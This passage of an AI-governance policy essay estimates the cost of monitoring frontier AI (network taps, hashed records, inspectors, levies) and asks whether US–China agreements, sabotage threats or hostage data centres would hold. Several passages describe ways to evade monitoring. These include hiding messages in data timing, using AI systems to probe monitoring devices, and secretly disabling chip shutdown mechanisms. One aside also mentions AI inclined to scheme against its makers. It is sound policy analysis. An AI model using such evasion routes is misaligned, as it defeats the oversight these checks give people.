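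The United States paid for START inspections until the treaty expired in 2009, and it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It did so despite a 1995 report by an American government inspector general, quoted by Krass, which said the country would be unable to meet the funding obligations of all the arms control agreements then under consideration.

Cost has affected how much monitoring governments agree to. New START's negotiators wanted a cheaper system than START's, and Krass found that negotiators on the nuclear test ban became more careful about expense in the mid-1990s, which he links to a declining sense of danger. Auditors complained that flying inspectors on military aircraft had added about $3 million to the cost of the CFE Treaty. Krass thinks nobody would have quibbled over that sum in 1988, when Europe was full of weapons. If an agreement succeeds for many years, the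 people voting on its budget may no longer remember why it seemed worth the money.

When a large contributor pays late, it is also hard to tell whether the reason is financial or political. A government that dislikes an inspectorate can weaken it without announcing that it is leaving or accusing anyone of a violation. It can withhold its dues, insist on a flat budget or leave important work to donors. The inspectors then work with older equipment and make fewer visits, and the other parties may not know for years whether the inspectors can still detect cheating.

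## What would monitoring frontier AI cost, and who could fund it?

Monitoring frontier AI would probably cost a few billion dollars a year, judging by rough arithmetic on the few published estimates. That is many times the IAEA's budget for nuclear verification, but at most about 1 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are investing.

The money would pay for research and equipment before an agreement starts, and for monitoring each year after that. The parties would also lose some secrecy and give up whatever benefits the forbidden AI would have brought. Nobody can reliably put a dollar value on either loss, but the lost benefits could be worth far more than the monitoring costs.

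### What would the equipment cost?

The broadest estimate comes from Plan A. 80,000 Hours, summarising Kokotajlo's July 2026 interview, puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and expects monitoring to add "maybe 0.1–1%" to the cost of each new data centre. The summary doesn't list the devices or their assumed prices, so both figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

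These estimates are at least consistent with each other. If the world's existing AI data centres had cost $1 trillion (an invented round number), 0.1 to 1 per cent of that would be $1 billion to $10 billion. The initial bill could be at the high end, because fitting devices into a finished building may cost more than including them in its design. Monitoring also seems likely to cost this little only if most AI chips are in a few large buildings. Kokotajlo thinks about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies.

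More detailed cost estimates exist for network taps, which copy the traffic on a data centre's cables without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, because fairly little data passes between a data centre and the outside world. Taps on the much busier links between the chips would have to record only samples of the traffic, and would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

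In principle the boundary taps could be enough, because every instruction, input and result has to pass through them. But an operator could hide messages in the timing of the data or in the labels that route it, so taps inside the building would provide a second check. Much of the technology already exists, and stock exchanges use such fast taps. Short copper cables between neighbouring chips are harder to tap than optical fibre, and nacicankaya expects taps for them to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

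*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a draft paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs roughly $8.2 billion. Boundary taps for it would cost less than $820,000, and internal taps $16 million to $123 million. Plan A's range implies $8 million to $82 million for all the monitoring equipment. Internal taps alone could therefore cost more than that, even without cameras, chip records or the secure computers that would check the taps' data.

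The cost also depends on what the states agree to. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would need "major investments" in developing and installing new infrastructure. Early research could reduce that cost, but it is easy to postpone because governments would have to pay for it before knowing whether there would ever be an agreement to verify.

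### A worked yearly budget

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. If monitoring equipment added 0.1 to 1 per cent to that spending, it would cost about $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion a year. An inspectorate of 1,000 people at $500,000 each, including travel, offices and secure computers, would add $0.5 billion. The total would be about $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion a year.

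This is arithmetic on assumed numbers, not a forecast. The next table extends it over longer periods, with 1,000 staff throughout and no inflation.

| Length of agreement | Investment stays at $725bn a year | Investment grows 10% a year | Investment falls at once to $72.5bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $6bn–39bn | $7bn–47bn | $3bn–6bn |
| 10 years | $12bn–78bn | $17bn–121bn | $6bn–12bn |
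| 20 years | $25bn–155bn | $52bn–425bn | $11bn–25bn |

With 10 per cent growth, around 70 per cent of the twenty-year cost falls in the second decade, so the governments that signed the agreement would leave most of the bill to their successors. An inspectorate would also struggle to cover so many new buildings with the same staff. If its staff grew as fast as investment, the twenty-year total would rise by about another $19 billion.

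Ten per cent may be too low for the next few years. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centres over 2025–2032, an average of almost $1.3 trillion a year. On that basis, the equipment would cost $1.3 billion to $13 billion a year.

The budget leaves out the initial hardware for existing data centres, everything that Chinese companies build, and the satellites and intelligence work needed to look for covert projects. It also leaves out upkeep, which could be large, since the CTBTO has spent less than a fifth of its money on building and upgrading stations. But the budget is too high in one respect, because some of the $725 billion pays for things other than AI data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses, that wouldn't need monitoring.

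Even the low total is about six times the IAEA's assured funding for nuclear verification. Governments could easily afford it, but it is harder to judge whether they would think it worth paying, because the limit in Gan's model is in units that nobody can convert into dollars.

### Who would do the inspecting?

According to Leklem and Maheshwari, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. That is about 4 to 38 times as much. Few private employers compete for chemical weapons inspectors, but AI companies would want to hire many of the people best qualified to inspect AI.

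Higher pay could solve part of this. If half of the inspectorate's $500 million went on salaries, it could give 100 specialists $1 million each and the other 900 people an average of about $167,000, which is more than arms inspectors earn now. It could not match the top of the market for everyone, because paying all 1,000 people $3 million each would cost $3 billion a year in salaries. A public body might also find it hard to defend paying some staff six times as much as their colleagues.

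A few specialists could handle the difficult judgements while technicians counted chips and maintained instruments, but the technicians would have to know when to call a specialist. Kokotajlo worries that a company could disguise dangerous training as harmless alignment research, and that visiting auditors without enough expertise would accept the explanation.

Under Plan A, rival companies, academics and other governments could do part of this work at their own expense, by searching the companies' published research records for violations in real time. The inspectorate would still need people who could tell whether those records were complete, but it would not have to employ every expert whose knowledge it used.

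Keeping experienced staff could be as hard as recruiting them. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Leklem and Maheshwari blame this for a loss of expertise. They expect AI's capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so people who know the current technology would need to revise inspection procedures constantly. An inspector who had left the industry five years earlier might have outdated training. Engineers borrowed from AI companies for a year or two would bring current knowledge, but they might be lenient toward a past or future employer.

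An inspectorate could probably hire AI researchers for less under a full pause than under a slowdown. A pause would put many of them out of work, while companies in a slowdown would still compete for the best ones. Inspectorate jobs would also give these researchers a reason not to join a covert project.

### What would the parties lose in secrecy?

Inspectors can replace some monitoring equipment, but they see more than it does. Suppose thirty inspectors lived beside the $8.2 billion campus, as Americans once did at the Votkinsk missile factory. At $500,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year. The most expensive equipment in Plan A's range would cost $82 million once. If it replaced all thirty inspectors and needed no upkeep, it would pay for itself in about five and a half years. It might be worth buying even if it were used for less time than that, because thirty engineers from a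 rival country could learn a great deal about how a company trains its models.

Equipment can keep the details private by recording only a hash of each message, a short code calculated from the message's data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but any change to the data would produce a different code.

According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, neither side has to trust the other's chips in such a system, because each can check the other's devices by repeating their calculations. The operator keeps the original data, including business secrets and customers' information, and the inspectors receive only signed hashes. The inspectors can later pick some of the hashes at random for a secure computer to check, and it reveals only the result.

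Plan A would protect customers' conversations but not training methods, so a company whose value rests on its methods would lose much of its advantage. The country with better methods would also lose more, because it has more to reveal. No single figure can therefore capture the effect of disclosure, which could hurt the United States while helping China.

### Why could the lost benefits cost far more?

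A one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt American data centre would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life, or over 5 per cent of its value, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Such a data centre costs about $4.1 billion to build at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, so monitoring equipment at 1 per cent of the construction cost would come to $41 million, less than a twelfth of the cost of the delay.

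That comparison covers only the data centre's own value, and a pause in AI development would not have to keep any data centre closed. The loss to everyone else would depend on what AI would have done without the agreement. Kokotajlo thinks automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. One day of that is about $110 billion, which is more than the most expensive monitoring in the budget with constant investment would cost over ten years.

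A delay might only postpone those benefits, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would prevent them. The net cost of a delay could therefore be enormous or negative, depending on how dangerous unrestrained development is, and people who disagree about that danger will also disagree about the cost.

Milder limits might cost very little. Kokotajlo estimates that frontier companies use perhaps half their compute for research and training. He suggests requiring them to use 80 per cent to serve customers. He tentatively guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 per cent, while the extra supply would make existing AI slightly cheaper.

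Companies would still have a strong reason to resist tighter limits. A follow-up post to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* predicts "tens of trillions of dollars" of economic pressure from industry against regulation. The post lists as future work a model of AI companies' valuations and profit margins under Plan A and under a long halt. Without that model, it is hard to know how much money the industry would have left to pay for monitoring.

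### Who could pay?

| Source of money | Stability over decades | Independence | If the agreement shrinks the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| National budgets | Depends on each country's yearly budget | Inspectors work for their own governments | Little direct effect |
| Assessed contributions | Regular in principle, often late in practice | Good, except towards the largest payers | Little direct effect |
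| Levy on new chips or data centres | Rises and falls with investment | Good if the agreement fixes the rate | Revenue falls, possibly to nothing |
| Payment by AI companies | Depends on the companies' finances | Weak if companies can bargain over payment | Payments fall as companies cut costs or fail |

Funding monitoring from national budgets would suit two rivals, as it did under INF and START, because neither government could stop the other's inspections by withholding money. But other countries may not trust the findings, and a government that loses interest can let its own inspectorate decline.

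An international body could give those countries findings they would trust more. The United States and China would probably pay the largest assessed contributions, so the body would need a reserve in case either paid late.

A levy of about 0.07 per cent on $725 billion of investment would cover the $500 million inspectorate if builders bought the monitoring equipment themselves. But if investment fell by nine-tenths, the same levy would raise only $50 million, enough to employ 100 people. If an agreement banned new data centres, the levy would raise nothing, although inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

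A yearly fee on chips already in use would provide steadier income than a levy on new investment, but it would also shrink as the chips wore out. Governments could instead build up a fund while investment was high. A levy of 0.5 per cent for five years would raise about $18 billion at the 2026 rate of investment. If the fund earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, it could pay for the 1,000-person inspectorate indefinitely, provided the inspectorate's costs rose no faster than prices. Each government would need to be confident that the other could not seize or freeze the fund.

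Collecting the levy at the chip factory would avoid arguments about who owes it. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that companies increasingly lease data centres or build them through joint ventures, so the company using the chips may not own them. The payments would also create another record of how many chips exist, which inspectors could compare with the declared total. However, an inspectorate that depended on chip sales for its funding might be reluctant to recommend restrictions that would reduce those sales.

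Plan A has a larger possible source of revenue. Governments would cap the growth of compute and companies would trade permits to build it, with the proceeds funding a dividend for citizens. A tiny share of the proceeds could pay for monitoring. But once people relied on the dividend for income, governments might want to raise the cap for financial reasons.

AI companies might accept some direct charges for monitoring. On 4 March 2026 seven of them, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, pledged to pay for the power supplies their data centres need, whether or not they use all the electricity (Buntz, 2026, *White House wins pledge from tech firms*). A similar rule for monitoring would keep money coming in after a data centre went idle. The precedent is limited, because the companies need electricity to do business but do not need inspectors. Buntz also questions whether the pledge changed anything,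 since many developers were already arranging their own power.

The companies' finances are another risk. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to surpass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Companies that had borrowed heavily for data centres could be in financial trouble if an agreement stopped them from using the chips as planned.

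A mix of funding sources would probably last longest. Governments could require companies to buy the monitoring equipment before opening a data centre, so a company that refused to pay couldn't open one. Each government could pay its own inspectors and keep a reserve fund for years when its legislature cut the budget. During a long halt, few companies would be building data centres, so governments would have to pay for almost everything or save the money beforehand.

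### Who pays for verification research now?

Research fellowships provide some of the money for monitoring. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, funded the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* through its autumn 2025 fellowship. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's data centre project through a separate research fellowship.

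Private firms are building some of the technology. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is making a pilot system that checks a declared computation by rerunning parts of it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes this system and also covers work at Lucid Computing. The AI Futures Project wants more work on equipment that would let existing data centres serve users but not train new models. Parts of that work are under way, and the AI Futures Project is considering cash prizes for research on this and other questions.

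Most of the larger sums are proposals. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI's work extends well beyond verification. The institute wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would build prototypes and test hardware, with philanthropists funding prizes. It also recommends research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation.

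IFP also wants the consortium to coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. If building costs fell in proportion to power capacity from Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a one-megawatt version would cost about $41 million, excluding monitoring equipment. Engineers could use it to measure what that equipment costs to install and maintain, which would narrow the tenfold range in the yearly budget.

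## Would an AI agreement hold, and what would keep it credible?

Rival states need reasons to stay in an AI agreement as well as the means to monitor it. Even with every sensor and inspector paid for, an agreement could collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did. The AI Futures Project doubts that the reasons to stay would last, so it wants to make quick use of the time an agreement provides. Supporters of a long halt think that fear of a shared catastrophe might be enough to keep both sides in. Sceptics doubt that Washington and Beijing would accept such terms, and some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage instead. Nobody can test these views on a real AI agreement, so they rest on judgement, simple models and comparisons with other weapons.

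### Using the time before the deal decays

Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, estimates a roughly 35–40 per cent chance that a deal would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. He thinks the two outcomes are about equally likely, and he warns that the estimate is very uncertain.

If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 8 to 10 per cent a year. The agreement would then have roughly a 40 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 5 to 8 per cent chance of lasting thirty. An even chance of lasting thirty years would require a yearly risk of about 2.3 per cent. The real risk would probably change over time. It might fall once both sides had seen the monitoring work, or rise as hidden chips became more useful.

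This risk is Lifland's main reason for preferring Plan A, which would leave more safety research finished if the deal ended early. He also guesses that a halt would be more likely to break down, since better AI could help build the technology that keeps a deal stable. He isn't confident, because more capable AI might also upset the deal. If collapse were very unlikely, he would rate the two plans about equally, and Plan S might be better.

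A deal can also lose its effect while everyone stays in it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how this might happen under Plan A. An Indian company publishes a new training method but leaves out some details, and the Indian regulator lets it pass. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter, European and American companies seem to have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. Later tests suggest that the method may make AI more inclined to scheme against its makers, and the president has to ask other leaders to give up something their companies already use. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half.

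*Introducing Plan A* expresses the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters would help voters and officials make better decisions. That might help in the later years, but regulators would need to make good decisions from the start.

Expecting the agreement to collapse can also make collapse more likely. If both governments think the deal will probably end within a decade, each has a reason to spend that decade preparing for the race that follows, and each will notice the other preparing. Plan A proposes preventing either side from keeping the computers it had built, which would leave both with less to prepare with.

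### Can fear of the same disaster sustain a halt?

MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to be catastrophic for everyone, including the country that builds it. A government that fully believed this would have no reason to cheat, even if inspectors could never catch it.

Gan's game gives a rough idea of how strong the belief would have to be. In the main example, advancing alone carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond, while keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. The two would be worth the same if leaders believed the chance of catastrophe was 34 per cent, and above that level cheating would be a mistake even if nobody noticed. But with the other numbers unchanged, a leader who expected the rival to race would still do better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (less than 0.5). So even if fear of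 catastrophe removed the temptation to cheat, each side could still need evidence that the other was holding back.

Another comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed to a weakness in this argument. Instead of building superintelligence, a state could break the rules by building AI slightly more capable than they allow, which would give it some advantage for only a little more risk. If both sides became more frightened, they would set a lower limit and then be tempted to go slightly above that one. On this view, whether states respect the limit depends on openness and a habit of keeping promises, not on how frightened they are.

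A halt may handle this problem better than a rising ceiling, because any large new training run would breach the halt, however capable the resulting model. Secret improvements to existing models would be hard to detect under either plan.

Supporters of a halt also think that advancing AI during the deal adds danger. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. He thinks they would probably push ahead even if the honest conclusion was to stop. His comments appear in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he doesn't think trying it would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

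The belief in a shared danger would have to survive for decades, through several changes of leader. Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so large sacrifices to delay it aren't justified. A successful halt could make that objection more persuasive, because researchers would have no new frontier systems to examine for warning signs, and people who had never seen a dangerous AI might wonder why the restrictions were needed.

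Time could also help by improving relations between rivals. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a supporter of a long halt pointed to how much Europe has changed since 1926. He said he would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development if the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now. That is possible, but the halt would first have to last through the years when the powers still distrusted each other.

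### Would Washington and Beijing accept the terms?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman (2026) accepts that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but he thinks they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees frontier research, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A offers China access to the best methods and time to catch up. Those terms might win over Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

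Inspectors can count chips, but Friedman thinks even an accurate count can't make a bad bargain acceptable. Although monitoring can show whether a state has kept a promise, it gives the state no reason to keep doing so after a new leader takes office or the balance of power shifts.

Friedman also doubts that either government could do its part. China can direct companies, land and electricity, but it is much less suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military work. The United States has strong courts and plenty of private expertise, but its president can't reorganise privately owned laboratories and data centres without Congress and the courts. Plan A requires each country to have both sets of strengths, and to account for about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years.

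China may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising power with those advantages might not believe that a short lead in AI could ruin it. In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the party falling behind usually does. That helps explain why the trailing party would propose an agreement, but the leading party would also have to accept it.

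Some American analysts think Beijing would sign an agreement and then cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control partly because American law would make American companies obey while China broke the rules. If Beijing did intend to cheat, an agreement would have to rely on inspections strong enough to enforce it, rather than on promises. Beijing also has reason to doubt Washington, which can lawfully leave an agreement, as it did with the Iran deal.

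Forecasters have not been optimistic either. In August 2025, before the two governments began their AI dialogue, forecasters on Metaculus' public question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance that both countries would join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development at 17 per cent by 2030, 26 per cent by 2035 and 36 per cent by 2040. These forecasts cover much weaker treaties than Plan A, and they are about joining a treaty, not staying in it. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought even the September 2026 results might be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

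Mowshowitz thinks political ideas often look hopelessly naive until the reasons for them become compelling. His example is the US government's response to Mythos, a model from Anthropic. He writes that an accurate description of that response would have sounded like fantasy a few months earlier. A frightening incident could change what leaders will accept, but it might equally make them race harder. It would also leave open Friedman's question about who gains from the terms.

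Friedman suggests starting with small steps: crisis hotlines, notifications, shared tests for particular dangers, visits to declared civilian data centres and, in return, some relief from export controls. Each side could reverse its concessions, a third party would help to settle disputes, and domestic laws would keep the arrangement going after an election. This plan is much closer to what the two governments have begun to do. But it may be too slow, because small steps restrain AI development very little and the danger that would justify larger ones might arrive before the two sides agree to them.

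### When monitoring reveals too much

Even rivals who want the same limits may be unable to agree on how to check them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model two states that would both be better off if they armed less. Neither will hold back without enough monitoring to deter the other from cheating. But the same monitoring may show each state where the other's forces are and how to defeat them, which limits how much either can safely allow.

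A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays below that limit. Otherwise, both states keep arming, even though each would prefer not to pay for arms. Coe and Vaynman apply the model to the Cold War, the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's government feared that giving weapons inspectors full access would also help the United States attack it, so it had a reason to obstruct them even when it had little left to hide.

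Gan's model also has a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring, but its maximum depends only on expense. If each inspection also exposed secrets, governments would tolerate less monitoring, and the agreement would stop being workable sooner.

For AI, some checks would expose much more sensitive information than others. Satellites can already see a large data centre, so counting the chips inside gives away fairly little. Inspectors checking what those chips are doing might have to see training methods, customers' data or military work, and might also get a chance to steal a model. A pause needs such checks more than a simple limit on the number of chips does.

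For privacy-preserving verification, engineers have proposed a system of hashes and secure computers that would let inspectors confirm that a calculation matched its declaration without seeing the calculation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state could then allow more monitoring before the monitoring threatened its security, so some deals that are impossible today might become possible.

A hash can hide a training method but not a building's location or power supply, which an attacker would need to know. Each side would also have to trust that the devices in its data centres were not being used to spy on it. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the rules for classifying what inspectors find, and the people who settle disputes.

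A cheating state would also attack the monitoring devices. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson warns that the state might use millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to look for weaknesses in the devices. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from helping with such a search. These safeguards would be awkward to arrange, because the engineers who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

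Plan A avoids part of the problem by having companies publish their training methods, since inspectors can't steal what everyone already knows.

### Could threats replace inspection?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate through AI, the others would sabotage the attempt. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. They argue that it already describes the situation, because data centres are so easy to damage.

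This avoids several of the problems that have ended treaties. It needs no ratification and has no expiry date. A state worried about its rival can look without the rival's permission and act without proving its case in public.

The threat of sabotage still needs monitoring to work, but spies would do it instead of inspectors. Before a state can sabotage a dangerous project, it has to know that the project exists, where it is and how far it has got. The threat might even encourage states to hide their work, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

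The nuclear comparison is weakest on when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know that it can. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, who had concluded that missiles might be in the air. With such poor evidence, a state could attack a harmless AI project, or wait for certainty and respond too late.

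One advantage of sabotage over nuclear retaliation is that it can be small. A government might spoil a single training run based on evidence too weak to justify an air strike. But repeated small attacks could start a conflict, and a state could use safety as an excuse to damage a competitor's industry.

Threats and inspections therefore seem to depend on each other. Inspectors can tell a government that a rival's project is harmless before the government attacks it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think mutual transparency could help prevent such mistakes. A credible threat gives the inspected state a reason to cooperate. But the two also conflict in the way Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival could use an inspector's list of data centres to choose targets.

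### Data centres as hostages

Plan A combines inspection with a threat meant to ensure that if the deal ends, it ends safely. China puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal dissolves, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working, so either side can shut down the other's chips by no longer sending the messages. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If this worked, both countries would lose most of what they had built during the deal, and neither would gain from breaking it.

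Davidson objects that the new data centres are "dry tinder", because they would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed and they survived. Published research would make this worse. Companies could study methods that the regulators had banned them from using, so a state that broke out of the deal could apply all of those methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try it, and a government might break out because it feared that someone else would do so first.

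How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one would hardly add to the danger. But if the risk was 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, then building up compute might create the disaster the deal was supposed to avoid.

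Destruction would also have to be very fast. A state that planned to cheat might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, keep copying its new AI elsewhere and prepare troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from the data centres. That becomes harder to arrange once other countries catch up. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to rely on its main rival to destroy them.

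Davidson worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres in response, China would lose its own too, and the United States might already have copied its better AI to safety. China might end up weaker than before. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Both also keep older chips in storage that the threat doesn't cover, and the United States owns 80 per cent of those while China owns 8 per cent. If everything else were destroyed, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

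As well as data centres, the parties would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. By then, these would make up much of the physical economy, so a president would have good reason to hesitate.

As one remedy, Davidson considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous. It would also contradict a principle that Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026, which is that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

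Friedman thinks the hostages could cause a crisis. A country can hide its nuclear submarines and still strike back after an attack, so it has less reason to shoot first. The owner of vulnerable data centres, however, might act early to avoid losing them. A government could also use the threat for purposes unrelated to AI safety. China might gain by destroying both countries' supplies of AI chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's. Canada and Mongolia would need persuading too. In one of the comments Mowshowitz collected, the writer asks why Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres when Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it.

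Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that the build-up makes sense only if covert projects are a serious enough worry that legal developers need to stay well ahead of them. Monitoring and the destruction of the data centres must also be reliable. If Davidson and Friedman are right about the destruction, the better plan is to limit the number of chips from the beginning.

### What the disagreement depends on

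Each side in this debate assumes a different kind of political will. Plan A needs governments that can make difficult technical judgements for ten years and sometimes tell their own companies to stop. A long halt needs simpler decisions but more patience. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, urged the US government to try Plan A's recommendations, but one commenter objected that recent political momentum pointed more towards Plan S. Public anger at AI companies might start a halt, but laws and institutions would have to sustain it after the anger faded. A threat of sabotage needs the least cooperation, but it needs a government willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival.

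A state's ability to respond depends on having options between complaining and destroying a rival's economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for offering almost none. When the two governments in the scenario disagree about a risky new method, the American president phones Xi, and they bargain, threaten and shout until they reach a compromise. The critic thinks governments would want to know the procedure for such disputes before they put their economies at each other's mercy. The AI Futures Project member replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought even a loosely organised deal would be better than none.

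That may be true of an existing deal, but a vague procedure makes a new one harder to get signed. A penalty that a government can impose quickly and later undo, such as suspending some chip deliveries, would be easier to believe than one that ruins both sides, though it would still have to work within the response window.

Protecting secrets matters most for plans that need inspectors to check how chips are used. If the privacy-preserving devices work, sceptics lose one of their best arguments, although the dispute over who gains from the deal remains. Otherwise, governments may have to settle for counting chips, which favours a plan that limits hardware.

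A government must also be willing to accuse a violator, and the evidence will often be weak. Suppose a rival cheats in one year out of twenty. Monitors raise an alarm in 90 per cent of the years when it cheats and in 5 per cent of the years when it doesn't. An alarm would be right slightly less than half the time. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the rival had cheated would be about 94 per cent. A right to make quick follow-up visits could therefore make an accusation much easier to justify, if there was time for one.

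Accusations can also do harm when nobody can settle them, and a government that makes them freely may find it no easier to hold an agreement together than one that never makes any. According to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), the Trump administration opened its new approach to arms control by accusing Russia and China of cheating, and alleged violations had already led the United States to leave the INF and Open Skies treaties. One of the accusations is that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020. No state can demand an on-site inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty to check this, because the treaty has never entered into force. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* reports that Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

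The last condition is that the agreement can end without leaving the world in more danger than before. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes dismantling the supply chain for AI chips at the start of the deal. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that print the most advanced designs, and would break up the teams that know how to build them. The commenter thinks that if the deal later failed, rebuilding all this and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough for governments to negotiate another agreement.

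A member of the project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but repeated the worry that hidden chips are worth more during a halt. The proposer answered that a covert project's AI would have few robots, factories or large data centres to take over. The project would have to build them, and other countries would probably notice.

Dismantling the supply chain would cause a stock market crash. The proposer guessed that adopting Plan A would cause one 30 to 50 per cent as large. But destroying chips becomes more expensive over time, so governments that are unwilling to do it at the start of an agreement are unlikely to find it easier ten years later, when they own far more chips and their economies depend on them.
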